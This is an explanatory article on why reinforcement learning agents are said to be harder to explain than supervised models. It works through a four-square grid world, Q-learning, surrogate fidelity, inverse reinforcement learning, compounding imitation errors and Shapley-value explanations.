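# Why reinforcement learning is harder to explain than supervised learning, and how its explanation methods are classified

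## Reinforcement learning, supervised learning and four kinds of explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and poker and that control robots. The agent receives no list of correct answers. It acts, gets a number back as its reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earned high numbers. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance, and a research field called explainable reinforcement learning tries to make it understandable to people. Writers in that field usually hold that such behaviour is harder to explain than the output of a model trained on labelled examples, and many of them sort explanation methods by scope and by timing. This claim and this classification rest on a few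 technical ideas, which are easiest to see in a very small example.

### Learning from labels and learning from reward

Supervised learning uses pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the correct output for it. Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives an example in which x is an 8 × 8 image and y is one of the 95 printable characters. The inputs come from a single fixed probability distribution, and the learner looks for the function with the smallest expected loss, where loss measures the gap between the predicted and correct outputs. The standard theory also assumes that the examples are independent, so one example has no influence on which comes next. Once trained, the model turns one input into one output. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) mentions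 a model that predicts a film's rating from its genre, duration and cast. Explaining why a film got a low rating means showing how those three known facts led to one number.

Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody can supply the correct outputs but attempts can still be scored. Barto and Dietterich compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The signal bar shows how good the current spot is but not which direction is better, so the searcher has to move to find out. The inputs have no fixed distribution, because the searcher's choice of where to stand determines the readings. Barto and Dietterich also point out that any supervised task can be recast as a reinforcement learning task by turning small losses into large rewards, but that in general a reinforcement learning task can't be converted into a supervised one.

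The phone example leaves out how an agent's actions usually change the situation it faces next. At each time step, the agent observes a state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state (a transition) and returns a reward, which is a single number. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state.

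The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, it shrinks rewards that arrive late, and when it is 1, a late reward counts as much as an early one. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 contributes about 0.86 to the return if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

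Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in its data and the timing of its feedback, as well as in its labels. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, stresses that observations are not independent and identically distributed and that feedback may not follow each decision. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met both problems when they trained an agent on video games. A reward could arrive thousands of time steps after the action that earned it, and successive screens were very similar. The data also shifted with the agent's behaviour. For example, if moving left currently looks best, most of the new training samples come from the left-hand side of the screen.

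### A world of four squares

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use a world small enough to work out by hand. It has four squares in two rows. Squares 1 and 2 form the bottom row, from left to right, and squares 3 and 4 are directly above them. Two goal squares lie above the top row, and entering either one ends the episode. The state is the agent's position (x, y), where x is the column and y is the row, with y = 1 at the bottom and y = 2 at the top. The agent starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability and can move north, east, south or west. A move that would take it off the grid leaves it where it is. Every move gives a reward of −1, entering a goal adds 10, and γ is 1.

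An action value, or Q-value, is the return an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Going north from square 3 brings rewards of −1 and 10, so its action value is −1 + 10 = 9. Going north from square 1 brings a reward of −1 and leads to square 3, where the agent can still collect 9, so its value is −1 + 9 = 8. The right-hand column works the same way, which gives the four values for north that Beechey and colleagues report (8, 8, 9 and 9). The same arithmetic gives the remaining action values for an agent that acts optimally after its first move.

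| Square | North | East | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (top left) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 (top right) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 (bottom left) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 (bottom right) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Moving east from square 3, for example, gives a reward of -1 and leads to square 4, which has a value of 9, for a total of 8. Moving west from square 3 runs into the edge, so the agent stays put with a reward of -1, and the total is again 8. North has the highest value in every row of the table, so the best policy is to go north everywhere, although the values differ between the rows of the grid.

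### How the agent learns the values, and what a network replaces

The agent does not start with this table. It has to estimate the values from experience, and a widely used method for doing so is Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in a 1992 paper. After each move, the method forms a fresh estimate of what the move was worth: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, as far as the agent can currently tell. It then shifts the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update as

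Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is one half. The agent begins in square 1 and happens to go north twice. Its first move earns −1 and leads to a square where all estimates are still 0, so the entry for north in square 1 becomes −0.5. Its second move earns 9 and ends the episode, which raises the entry for north in square 3 to 4.5. The best move in square 1 now has the lowest estimate of the four, because the three untried moves are still at 0. If the agent goes north twice again in its second episode, the new estimate for the first move is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and its entry rises from −0.5 to 1.5. A third such episode raises it to 3.625. With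 more repeats, the entries for north in squares 1 and 3 approach 8 and 9.

A supervised learner would have been given the pair (square 1, north) at the outset, but the Q-learning agent never is. Instead, information about the goal spreads backwards, by one square per episode in this example. Designers usually also have the agent try some moves it currently rates below others, because a low early estimate can be wrong, as it was for north in square 1 after the first episode. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability. Mnih and colleagues started with entirely random play and reduced the probability of a random action to one in ten over the first million frames.

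A table of sixteen numbers is easy to store and read, but a video game has far too many screens for a table. A table also treats each situation separately, so nothing learned about one screen carries over to a nearly identical one. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network. Its input was the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Its output was an estimated action value for each legal action, of which there were between 4 and 18, depending on the game. The layer sizes they report imply roughly 680,000 adjustable weights. Training changes those weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the new estimate from the Q-learning rule. That estimate also comes from the network, so the targets move as the weights change, whereas the targets in supervised learning stay fixed. The same design, trained separately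 on seven Atari games, beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

Deep reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning in which a neural network represents the action values or the policy. The network replaces the table, while states, actions, rewards and returns stay the same. But this change matters a great deal to anyone trying to understand the agent. In the table, the value of going north from square 3 has its own cell, which can be changed without affecting any other. The network uses the same weights to compute values for many screens, so no weight belongs to any one screen. An agent in the four-square world doesn't need a network, so it can help separate the difficulties caused by reward and delay from those caused by the network.

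### Global, local, intrinsic and post-hoc

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify explanations by scope and timing. Scope is how much the explanation covers. A global explanation covers the whole policy, and a local explanation covers one decision in one state. Timing is when the explanation is produced. For an intrinsic explanation, the designers restrict the policy from the start to a form that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, so the reader can consult the policy itself. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished policy. Either scope can go with either timing, which gives four kinds of explanation.

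The first kind of explanation is intrinsic and global. For example, an agent's policy could be a written rule with two branches: if y = 1, go north, with an expected return of 8; if y = 2, go north, with an expected return of 9. Both branches give the same action, so without the expected returns the rule would reduce to "go north". The explanation is global because the rule is the whole policy, and intrinsic because the agent acts by consulting the rule itself.

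The branch for y = 1 explains why the agent went north from square 1. This explanation is intrinsic and local, and it takes no extra work once the rule exists. Saulières therefore classifies readable policies as explanations of the policy, and treats the explanation of a single action as something that follows from them.

Post-hoc methods are used when the policy is a trained network that nobody can read directly. For a global explanation, an analyst can feed the network each of the four squares, record the action it selects, and fit a decision tree to the four resulting pairs. The tree is a surrogate policy, a simpler policy built to imitate a complex one. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that this turns the task into classification, with the state as the input and the network's action as the label. The tree is therefore trained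 by supervised learning, but its labels record what the network does, which may not be the best action. If the network has learned well, the tree here has a single leaf marked "north". Milani and colleagues caution that the reader of a surrogate sees an approximation, not the original policy.

The post-hoc, local case is a heat map, or saliency map, for one move. If the network receives the grid as a picture, the analyst blurs one patch, runs the network again, notes how far the output has shifted, and repeats this for every patch. The patches that shift the output most get the strongest colour. Heat maps of the same move by the same network can differ depending on which output the analyst measures. For a move north from square 1, hiding the agent's row should not change the choice of action, because north is correct in both rows, so an ideal map of the choice would be blank. A map of the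 predicted return could show colour, because the expected return is 8 in one row and 9 in the other.

### Fidelity

Surrogates and heat maps can misrepresent the policy, unlike a written rule that is itself the policy. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the original policy does. For a surrogate, Bekkemoen describes a simple measure of fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the original. A tree that agrees with the network in three of the four squares has a fidelity of 75 per cent.

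That figure depends on which states go into the count. If the agent always started in square 1 and went north, it would visit only squares 1 and 3, and a tree with a mistake in square 4 would score 100 per cent on those states. Milani and colleagues note more generally that a surrogate learns from situations that came up while the original policy was running, and it may do badly in new ones.

High fidelity also doesn't guarantee good performance. Suppose two trees each match the network everywhere except in square 4, so both have a fidelity of 75 per cent. The first tree sends the agent west to square 3 and then north, a detour that loses it a single point. The second sends the agent east into the edge of the grid, where it stays forever and loses a point at every step.

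### Two words without settled meanings

Researchers disagree on how "interpretable" and "explainable" relate. In their survey, Puiutta and Veith found that some writers use "transparency" or "comprehensibility" as synonyms for "interpretability", while others distinguish between them. They proposed using "interpretability" to cover both extracting an explanation and putting it in a form that non-experts can understand. In another survey of the field, Bekkemoen distinguishes a passive property (interpretability) from an active one (explainability), but instead uses "explainability" as the term for both together.

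In *GFGE*, a conceptual paper on explanation methods in general, Zhong (2026) finds that authors still take three positions on how "interpretable" and "explainable" are related. Some hold that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that an explainable model is always interpretable but that an interpretable one may fail to yield a valid explanation. A third group uses the two words interchangeably. A method's label is therefore weak evidence of what it does, and it is safer to check whether people are reading the policy that runs or something an analyst derived from it afterwards.

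## Why reinforcement learning is said to be harder to explain

Feriani and Hossain (2020) make this claim in *Single and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for AI-Enabled Wireless Networks*, a tutorial for engineers who design 6G mobile networks. They note that most explanation methods suit supervised learning, and that explaining a reinforcement learning agent is harder "due to its unsupervised nature and the dependence on complex DNN" (deep neural networks). Because of this dependence, they conclude, it is hard to make an agent readable from the start, so researchers prefer post-hoc methods.

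Feriani and Hossain don't explain what they mean by an "unsupervised nature". They probably mean that reinforcement learning has no labels, which is true, but the phrase is wrong if read literally. Unsupervised learning usually means looking for hidden structure in unlabelled data, for example by sorting customers into groups with similar habits, and nothing outside the data scores the result. A reinforcement learning agent does receive a score, and everything it learns depends on that score. Their own introduction lists supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning as three separate settings, and Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) divide machine learning the same way in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*.

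Krajna and colleagues give a different list of reasons: the credit assignment problem (working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward), delayed rewards, and data that can't be assumed to be independent and identically distributed. They use the list to explain why so few articles on explanation deal with reinforcement learning, which is a different question from why an agent is hard to understand. There could also be few articles because the field is young. They do call the task "inherently distinct and more challenging" than its supervised counterpart, and other writers cite the same difficulties. But some of these difficulties arise during training, and it takes a further argument to show that they still matter to someone who wants to understand the finished agent.

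### Reward is not a label

A reward measures how good the agent's action was but does not show whether another action would have been better. This makes it evaluative feedback, whereas a label in supervised learning is instructive because it gives the right answer.

In the four-square world, moving north, east, south or west from square 1 earns the same immediate reward, −1, so that reward can't be used to rank the moves. North is better only because of where it leads.

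The lack of labels matters most to someone who wants to know whether a decision was a mistake. If a classifier calls a fox a dog, an analyst can find the error by checking the label, then look for the features that caused it. An agent's actions have no labels to check. In the four-square world, the analyst can compare them with the table of optimal values instead, but nobody has such a table for Go or city traffic.

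There may also be more than one right answer. Suppose the designer removes the goal above square 3 and keeps the one above square 4. Square 1 now has two best routes, north-east-north and east-north-north, which both give a return of 7. An agent that always starts with north has made no error, but the reward doesn't favour north over east. The agent's preference comes from chance events in training, such as which route it tried first.

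Besides lacking labels, a reinforcement learning agent has no fixed training set. This is a practical problem because several supervised explanation methods rely on one, as Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They focus on counterfactual explanations, which give a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough. The usual way to find such a change is to minimise a loss over the training data, where the loss favours closeness to the original input and the desired output. For a reinforcement learning agent, an analyst can instead use a record of the states it passed through during training. But those states depend on the policy the agent was following at the time, and many of them may come from early training,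 when it acted almost at random.

The missing label makes a decision harder to judge, but not harder to trace back to its inputs, because many explanations never use the label. A heat map for an image classifier, for example, marks the pixels that affected the output, whether or not the output was correct. Gajcin and Dusparic stress that supervised and reinforcement learning are identical at this level, because in both a model takes in a set of features and produces one output. Any method that needs only inputs and outputs can therefore be applied to an agent's choice in a single state. Researchers have done this with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values (each feature's share of an outcome, averaged over every order of revealing the features).

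### Reasons that lie in the future

A classifier's task ends when it produces an output, but an agent's action often makes sense only in light of what happens later, as when a chess player gives up a piece to win the game ten moves on. Bekkemoen argues that explanation methods for supervised learning can't capture these longer-term consequences and that the field therefore needs new methods.

Credit assignment is difficult even in a very short episode. Suppose an agent in square 1 bumps into the western edge, then goes north twice. Its rewards are −1, −1 and 9, for a return of 7. Both moves north were necessary and the move west was wasted, but the whole bonus of 10 arrives with the last move, so an observer who looked only at the rewards would give that move all the credit. To assign credit correctly, the observer has to compare each action with its alternatives. In square 1, west has a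 value of 7 and north has a value of 8, so the bump reduced the return by one point.

Such comparisons require knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In this example, sixteen action values provide that information. But an episode of 100 steps with two choices at each step has 2¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so nobody can find out which actions were useful by trying every combination.

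*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, makes the general argument that explanation has different requirements in reinforcement learning because past, present and future actions may all relate to one long-term goal. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key of any colour and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent went right, there are several good answers: it had picked up the blue key earlier, the blue lock is some way off in that direction, and it prefers a fast route over the ice to a slower, safer one. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that a heat map of the current state leaves out such causes, including the agent's plan, its goal and outside events.

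That argument needs a qualification, because in the standard model a policy responds only to the current state. If carrying the blue key affects the agent's choice, the state must include the fact that the agent has it, and a heat map can in principle highlight that. Future events can't affect the current choice, and a network that maps screens to actions doesn't have to predict them. Training may simply have adjusted its weights after similar moves turned out well.

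A reinforcement learning agent's move can be explained by purpose ("It went right because the lock is there") or by mechanism ("These inputs and weights gave the highest output to *right*"), and both explanations can be true of the same move. The mechanism is no harder to trace than a classifier's. Reinforcement learning adds the question of purpose, since nobody asks what a classifier was trying to achieve when it labeled a picture a dog.

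Some agents do consider the future when they choose an action. Feriani and Hossain describe decision-time planning, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to try out sequences of actions before each move. It then takes the most promising action and discards the values it estimated. AlphaZero also searches ahead before each move. These agents simulate possible futures to choose their actions, and an analyst can read those futures if the program saves them.

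Even a correct action value is a poor summary of future rewards. The value of 8 for going north from square 1 is the sum of −1, −1 and 10, but those rewards can't be recovered from the total. An action that brings 8 for certain has the same value as one that brings 16 half the time and nothing otherwise, so a user can't tell from the value whether the agent is taking a risk.

### Many goals, one behaviour

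Explaining an action by its purpose requires knowing the purpose, which can't be identified from behaviour alone. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour. They derived all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that a key issue is "degeneracy", meaning that there is a large set of such functions.

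Their condition takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the reward R depends only on the state, and call the action that the policy takes in each state a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The value of each state under the policy is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

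Here I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better next states on average, so P₁V must be at least as large as PₐV in every state. The reward of the current state drops out of the comparison because it is the same for every action, a step that Oh sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides. Substituting the expression for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

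This is a list of linear inequalities, and many reward functions satisfy all of them. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because then every policy is optimal. Multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding two solutions gives another solution.

The four-square world shows how different the solutions can be. Let each move out of a square have its own positive cost, c₁ to c₄, and let both goals have the same value g, which may be positive or negative. Going north everywhere is optimal as long as neither sideways detour is cheaper:

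c₃ ≤ c₂ + c₄ and c₄ ≤ c₁ + c₃

In the original version, every cost is 1 and g is 10. In a second version, the costs are 5, 1, 2 and 3 for squares 1 to 4, and g is −20. From square 1, going north twice gives −5 − 2 − 20 = −27. The detour through squares 2 and 4 gives −5 − 1 − 3 − 20 = −29, and staying on the grid forever gives a lower total than either. The best policy is still to go north everywhere. An observer sees the same moves in both versions, although the first agent is moving towards a reward and the second is accepting a penalty to avoid the cost of further moves.

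Watching for longer doesn't help, because the two agents behave the same way in every state. Theorists call this partial identifiability, meaning that the data rule out some reward functions but still fit more than one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. For a class of problems that reward some randomness in the policy, they found that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant after seeing behaviour for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

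Changing the environment helps because it can make the two agents act differently. Suppose every square also has an exit that ends the episode with no penalty. The agent that gets 10 at the goal still goes north from square 1, because 8 is better than 0. The agent that faces a penalty of 20 takes the exit immediately.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on who wants the explanation. The engineers who trained an agent normally know its reward function, since they wrote or chose it, but an outsider who sees only the behaviour doesn't. Even the engineers can be mistaken about what the agent is pursuing, because some agents learn a wrong goal that fits the rewards seen in training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations.

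A similar ambiguity exists in supervised learning. A classifier that is always right minimises any loss function that penalises errors, whether the penalty for calling a fox a dog is 1 or 1,000. The ambiguity seldom causes trouble, because people rarely explain a classifier's output by its aims.

### Small errors in a long episode

The dependence between successive states, the last item on Krajna and colleagues' list, makes learning harder and also affects attempts to replace a trained agent with a simpler surrogate policy. The usual theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from examples. Here, the expert is the trained network. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that researchers usually treat imitation as ordinary supervised learning, even though the copy's actions influence the states it will face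 next. They showed that errors can compound as a result, and their upper bound on how much worse the copy performs than the expert grows with the square of the episode's length.

The derivation of the bound assumes that an episode has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and that both policies are deterministic. Let εₜ be the probability that the surrogate picks a different action from the network at step t, measured on the states that the network visits, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the episode.

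1. Start both policies in the same state and give them the same luck. As long as the surrogate has copied every action, it is in the same state as the network, so the measured error rate applies.
2. The probability that the surrogate deviates for the first time at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
3. After that, the surrogate may be in states the network never visits, where the measured error rate gives no information. In the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step while the network would have paid 0. Including step t, there are T − t + 1 such steps, which is at most T.
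4. Multiplying the probability by the loss and adding up over all steps gives an expected extra cost of at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T). The sum in brackets is Tε, so the total is at most T²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

J(surrogate) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of an episode.

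Suppose the error rate is 1 per cent. A classifier then makes one mistake, on average, in 100 independent images, and a mistake on one image has no effect on the next. A surrogate with a 1 per cent chance of deviating at each step of a 100-step episode is different, because its first deviation may spoil every later step. On average, about 37 of the 100 steps fall at or after the first deviation.

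The bound is useless at these numbers, because T²ε is 100² × 0.01 = 100 and no policy can lose more than 100 in 100 steps. The growth is easier to see at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, where an average of about 4.9 steps fall at or after the first deviation in a 100-step episode, and about 18.8 in a 200-step episode. Doubling the episode length nearly quadruples the number of such steps, whereas going from 100 to 200 independent images only doubles the expected number of mistakes, from 0.1 to 0.2.

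The worst case can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output. For a sequence of 100 items and an error rate of 1 per cent, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes. The formula matches a process in which one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip reverses it.

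### When the bound is too pessimistic

In most tasks, mistakes add less cost than this. Ross and colleagues prove a smaller bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. In the four-square world, the worst single move is south from the top row, which lowers the return from 9 to 7, so u is 2. When u stays small however long the episode is, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T instead of T². When one wrong move can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

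The milder bound holds only if ε is the error rate on the states that the surrogate itself visits. The earlier decision tree's only mistake is to go east into the edge from square 4. In the network's episodes, the tree is wrong in one visit out of four. When the tree acts by itself, it gets stuck at square 4 in half of all episodes, so its error rate on the states it visits is far higher.

Ross and colleagues therefore proposed a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first copies the expert's recorded episodes. It then acts by itself, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached. These new state-action pairs join the training data for the next round. In theory, with unlimited data in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to T is enough to produce at least one policy whose error rate on the states it reaches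 itself is close to the lowest that any single policy could have achieved on the collected data.

This procedure can be slow and expensive with a human expert, but an analyst can query a trained network as often as needed. Compounding errors are therefore easier to deal with when explaining an agent than when copying a person, though the analyst needs a way to run the surrogate and see which states it reaches.

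The quadratic growth in T also depends on measuring error one step at a time. Let δ be the probability that the surrogate deviates at any point in an episode. The extra cost is then at most δT, because an episode has T steps and each can add at most 1. Suppose the analyst has N candidate policies, including one that copies the network perfectly, and picks a candidate that matches the network throughout n recorded episodes. A candidate that deviates in more than a fraction δ of episodes passes this test with probability below e^(−δn). With a million candidates and 2,000 recorded episodes, the analyst can be 99 per cent sure that δ is below about 0.9 per cent. This limit on δ doesn't depend on the length of the episodes, so the bound on the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

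The argument assumes that at least one candidate surrogate reproduces the network perfectly. But people choose a surrogate because it is small, and a small decision tree may be unable to reproduce a large network exactly. In that case, no candidate may pass the test, and the argument no longer rules out quadratic growth.

Errors compound only when someone uses a simplified policy to predict or reproduce behaviour over many steps, so this problem does not affect an explanation of one decision in one state. A surrogate with 99 per cent fidelity can predict the network's next action well but still be a poor guide to where the network will be 100 steps later.

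### What deep networks add

The other half of Feriani and Hossain's claim is that reinforcement learning depends on deep networks. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) also stress the size of these models, which normally have thousands or even millions of parameters. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that balance several objectives, still describes the agents that post hoc methods explain as typically opaque networks, chosen for their performance.

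But a deep network is no easier to understand when it sorts photographs than when it plays a video game. Gajcin and Dusparic attribute the lack of transparency in both supervised and reinforcement learning to the same source, the black-box model. Using a deep network makes an agent harder to understand than a small decision tree, but it doesn't explain why the agent should be harder to understand than a classifier built from a similar network.

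Delay, the ambiguity of goals and the dependence between states make an agent hard to explain even without a network. The agent in the four-square world can act from a table of sixteen numbers. Anyone can read the row for square 1 and see that the agent chose north because it has the highest value. The table also shows how much worse each alternative is, so the missing label doesn't make the choice harder to explain. But the entry of 8 doesn't show which rewards it is made of, and the agent's moves are still consistent with both the prize and the fine. An agent that follows a simplified copy of the table can still get stuck in square 4.

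A policy can be too large for a reader to understand even if it doesn't use a neural network. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares of a noughts-and-crosses board with X, O or a blank, and several thousand of them can occur in play. A full table of the best moves would be exact and completely transparent, but hardly anyone could take it in.

Networks do add one difficulty specific to reinforcement learning, which is that they make the agent's value estimates less trustworthy. Feriani and Hossain explain that Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to settle on the correct values eventually, but Q-learning with a network is not. Estimates can become unstable when training combines a network or other approximation, targets built from the agent's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being learned. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

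Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of actions, because it takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 6 in three cases out of four and 4 otherwise, which averages 5.5. A classifier's training labels don't have this upward bias because they are fixed.

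Heuillet and colleagues add that developers find deep agents hard to debug because the fault can lie in the environment and its reward function, the encoding of the observations, the network, or the training algorithm. This is a fair point about finding the cause of bad behaviour, which may lie outside the network.

### What rewards, values and simulators offer in return

Explanations of reinforcement learning can also draw on information that a classifier lacks. Milani and colleagues see the sequential setting as an opportunity as well as a problem. They observe that many existing methods copy the supervised set-up, and they recommend making more use of features particular to reinforcement learning, namely the reward, models of how actions affect the environment, and the agent's behaviour over long periods.

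The reward can be used to answer questions about purpose if the designer splits it into meaningful parts. In the four-square world, the natural parts are the penalty for moving and the bonus for reaching a goal, and the agent can learn a separate value for each.

| Move from square 3 | Cost of moving | Goal bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| East | −2 | 10 | 8 |

A user who asks why the agent didn't go east can see that both moves lead to the same bonus but east takes one more step. The method also shows the components that a single action value hides. However, Milani and colleagues point out that the designer has to choose these components before training, so the method can't be applied to an existing agent.

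Value estimates can also show which decisions matter. Milani and colleagues describe one measure, the gap between the best and worst action values in a state. In the four-square world, the gap is 9 − 7 = 2 in the top row and 8 − 7 = 1 in the bottom row, so a wrong move can do more damage in the top row. An analyst with thousands of hours of recorded behaviour can use such a measure to choose which moments to watch. Gajcin and Dusparic caution that the values are only the agent's approximations and are hard to compare between agents. The measure also misses moments that matter for other reasons, such as a change of goal or an outside event that disrupts the agent's plan.

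A simulator may be the most useful of these resources. Feriani and Hossain note that agents often train in one because interaction with the real system is expensive, so it is usually still available for explaining the agent. If a user asks what would have happened had the agent gone east, the analyst can run that case in the simulator. In one method that Gajcin and Dusparic review, the program runs the agent's policy and the user's alternative from the same state for a set number of steps, then reports how the outcomes differ. With a model that predicts film ratings, an analyst can change a film's genre and see the new prediction, but the prediction has no consequences inside the model to follow.

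A policy that works well in simulation may do worse in the real system, a problem Feriani and Hossain call the "reality gap". The gap also affects explanations. If a simulated mobile network handles congestion differently from the real one, a comparison between two ways of routing traffic may be accurate for the simulation but wrong for the real network.

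## Mathematical results on explaining actions, episodes and whole models

Applying an explanation method from supervised learning, such as SHAP, to a trained agent always produces numbers, but understanding what they measure requires some theory. Such theory now exists for Shapley values, for explanations of several consecutive decisions, and for whether one decision is easier to explain than a whole model.

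### Dividing credit among features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A vote needs a majority, so no party can win alone but any two can win together. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the credit goes to the party that gives it a majority, which is always the second to join. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Party C therefore has as much power as A or B, despite having only 2 seats.

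When the method explains a model, the features are the players. Let v(C) be the model's output when it knows only the features in a set C. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, |C| is the number of features in C, and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of C come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i joins the set. With two features, the formula is the average of the change when feature i comes first and the change when it comes second.

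Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula meets four fairness conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Players who always contribute the same amount must get the same credit, and a player who never contributes anything must get none. If someone combines two games into a weighted sum, the credits must combine the same way.

### Credit for a forecast

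Several research groups have run SHAP on an agent's value estimates. Beechey and colleagues used the four-square world to show how easily people can misread the results. The agent always goes north, which is worth 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the top row, and it spends equal time in all four squares. Its features are its coordinates, x and y. In square 1, where x and y are both 1, the average action value depends on what an observer knows, as shown below.

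| Known features | Squares the agent may be in | Average value of north |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| y = 1 | 1, 2 | 8 |
| x = 1 | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| Both | 1 | 8 |

Learning y lowers the average by 0.5 whether or not the observer already knows x, so

φ_y = ½ [(8 − 8.5) + (8 − 8.5)] = −0.5

The same calculation gives x a credit of 0. If someone hid y from the agent, it would still go north and still collect 8 points, so a user would be wrong to conclude from these numbers that the agent's vertical position is harming its performance. The −0.5 instead measures how far an observer should lower a forecast of the return after learning that the agent is in the bottom row.

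In noughts and crosses, the same method can miss features that matter. Suppose the agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, with a reward of 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every game ends in a draw, so every position the agent reaches has a value of 0 and no square can change the forecast. All nine squares therefore get zero credit, even when the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square.

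Running the method on the policy avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether a feature that influences the agent's action also affects its performance. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a road junction where left and right are equally good. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. The sign deserves a lot of credit for the decision to turn left but none for the agent's good performance, because the journey would have been just as long without the sign.

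### Recomputing the policy when features are hidden

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues proposed fixing this by asking how the agent would act if it lacked some of the features, and then measuring the return it would actually get. The calculation has three steps for one state s and one set of known features.

1. Find all states that share the known features with s, and weight each by how often the agent visits it.
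2. Average the agent's action probabilities over those states. Among all policies that use only the known features, this average stays closest to the original in squared error.
3. Compute the expected return from s when the agent follows the averaged policy whenever it is in s and its normal policy everywhere else.

The Shapley formula uses these returns as v(C). In the four-square world, all the actions being averaged are "go north", so the average is too. The return from square 1 is therefore always 8, and both features correctly get zero credit.

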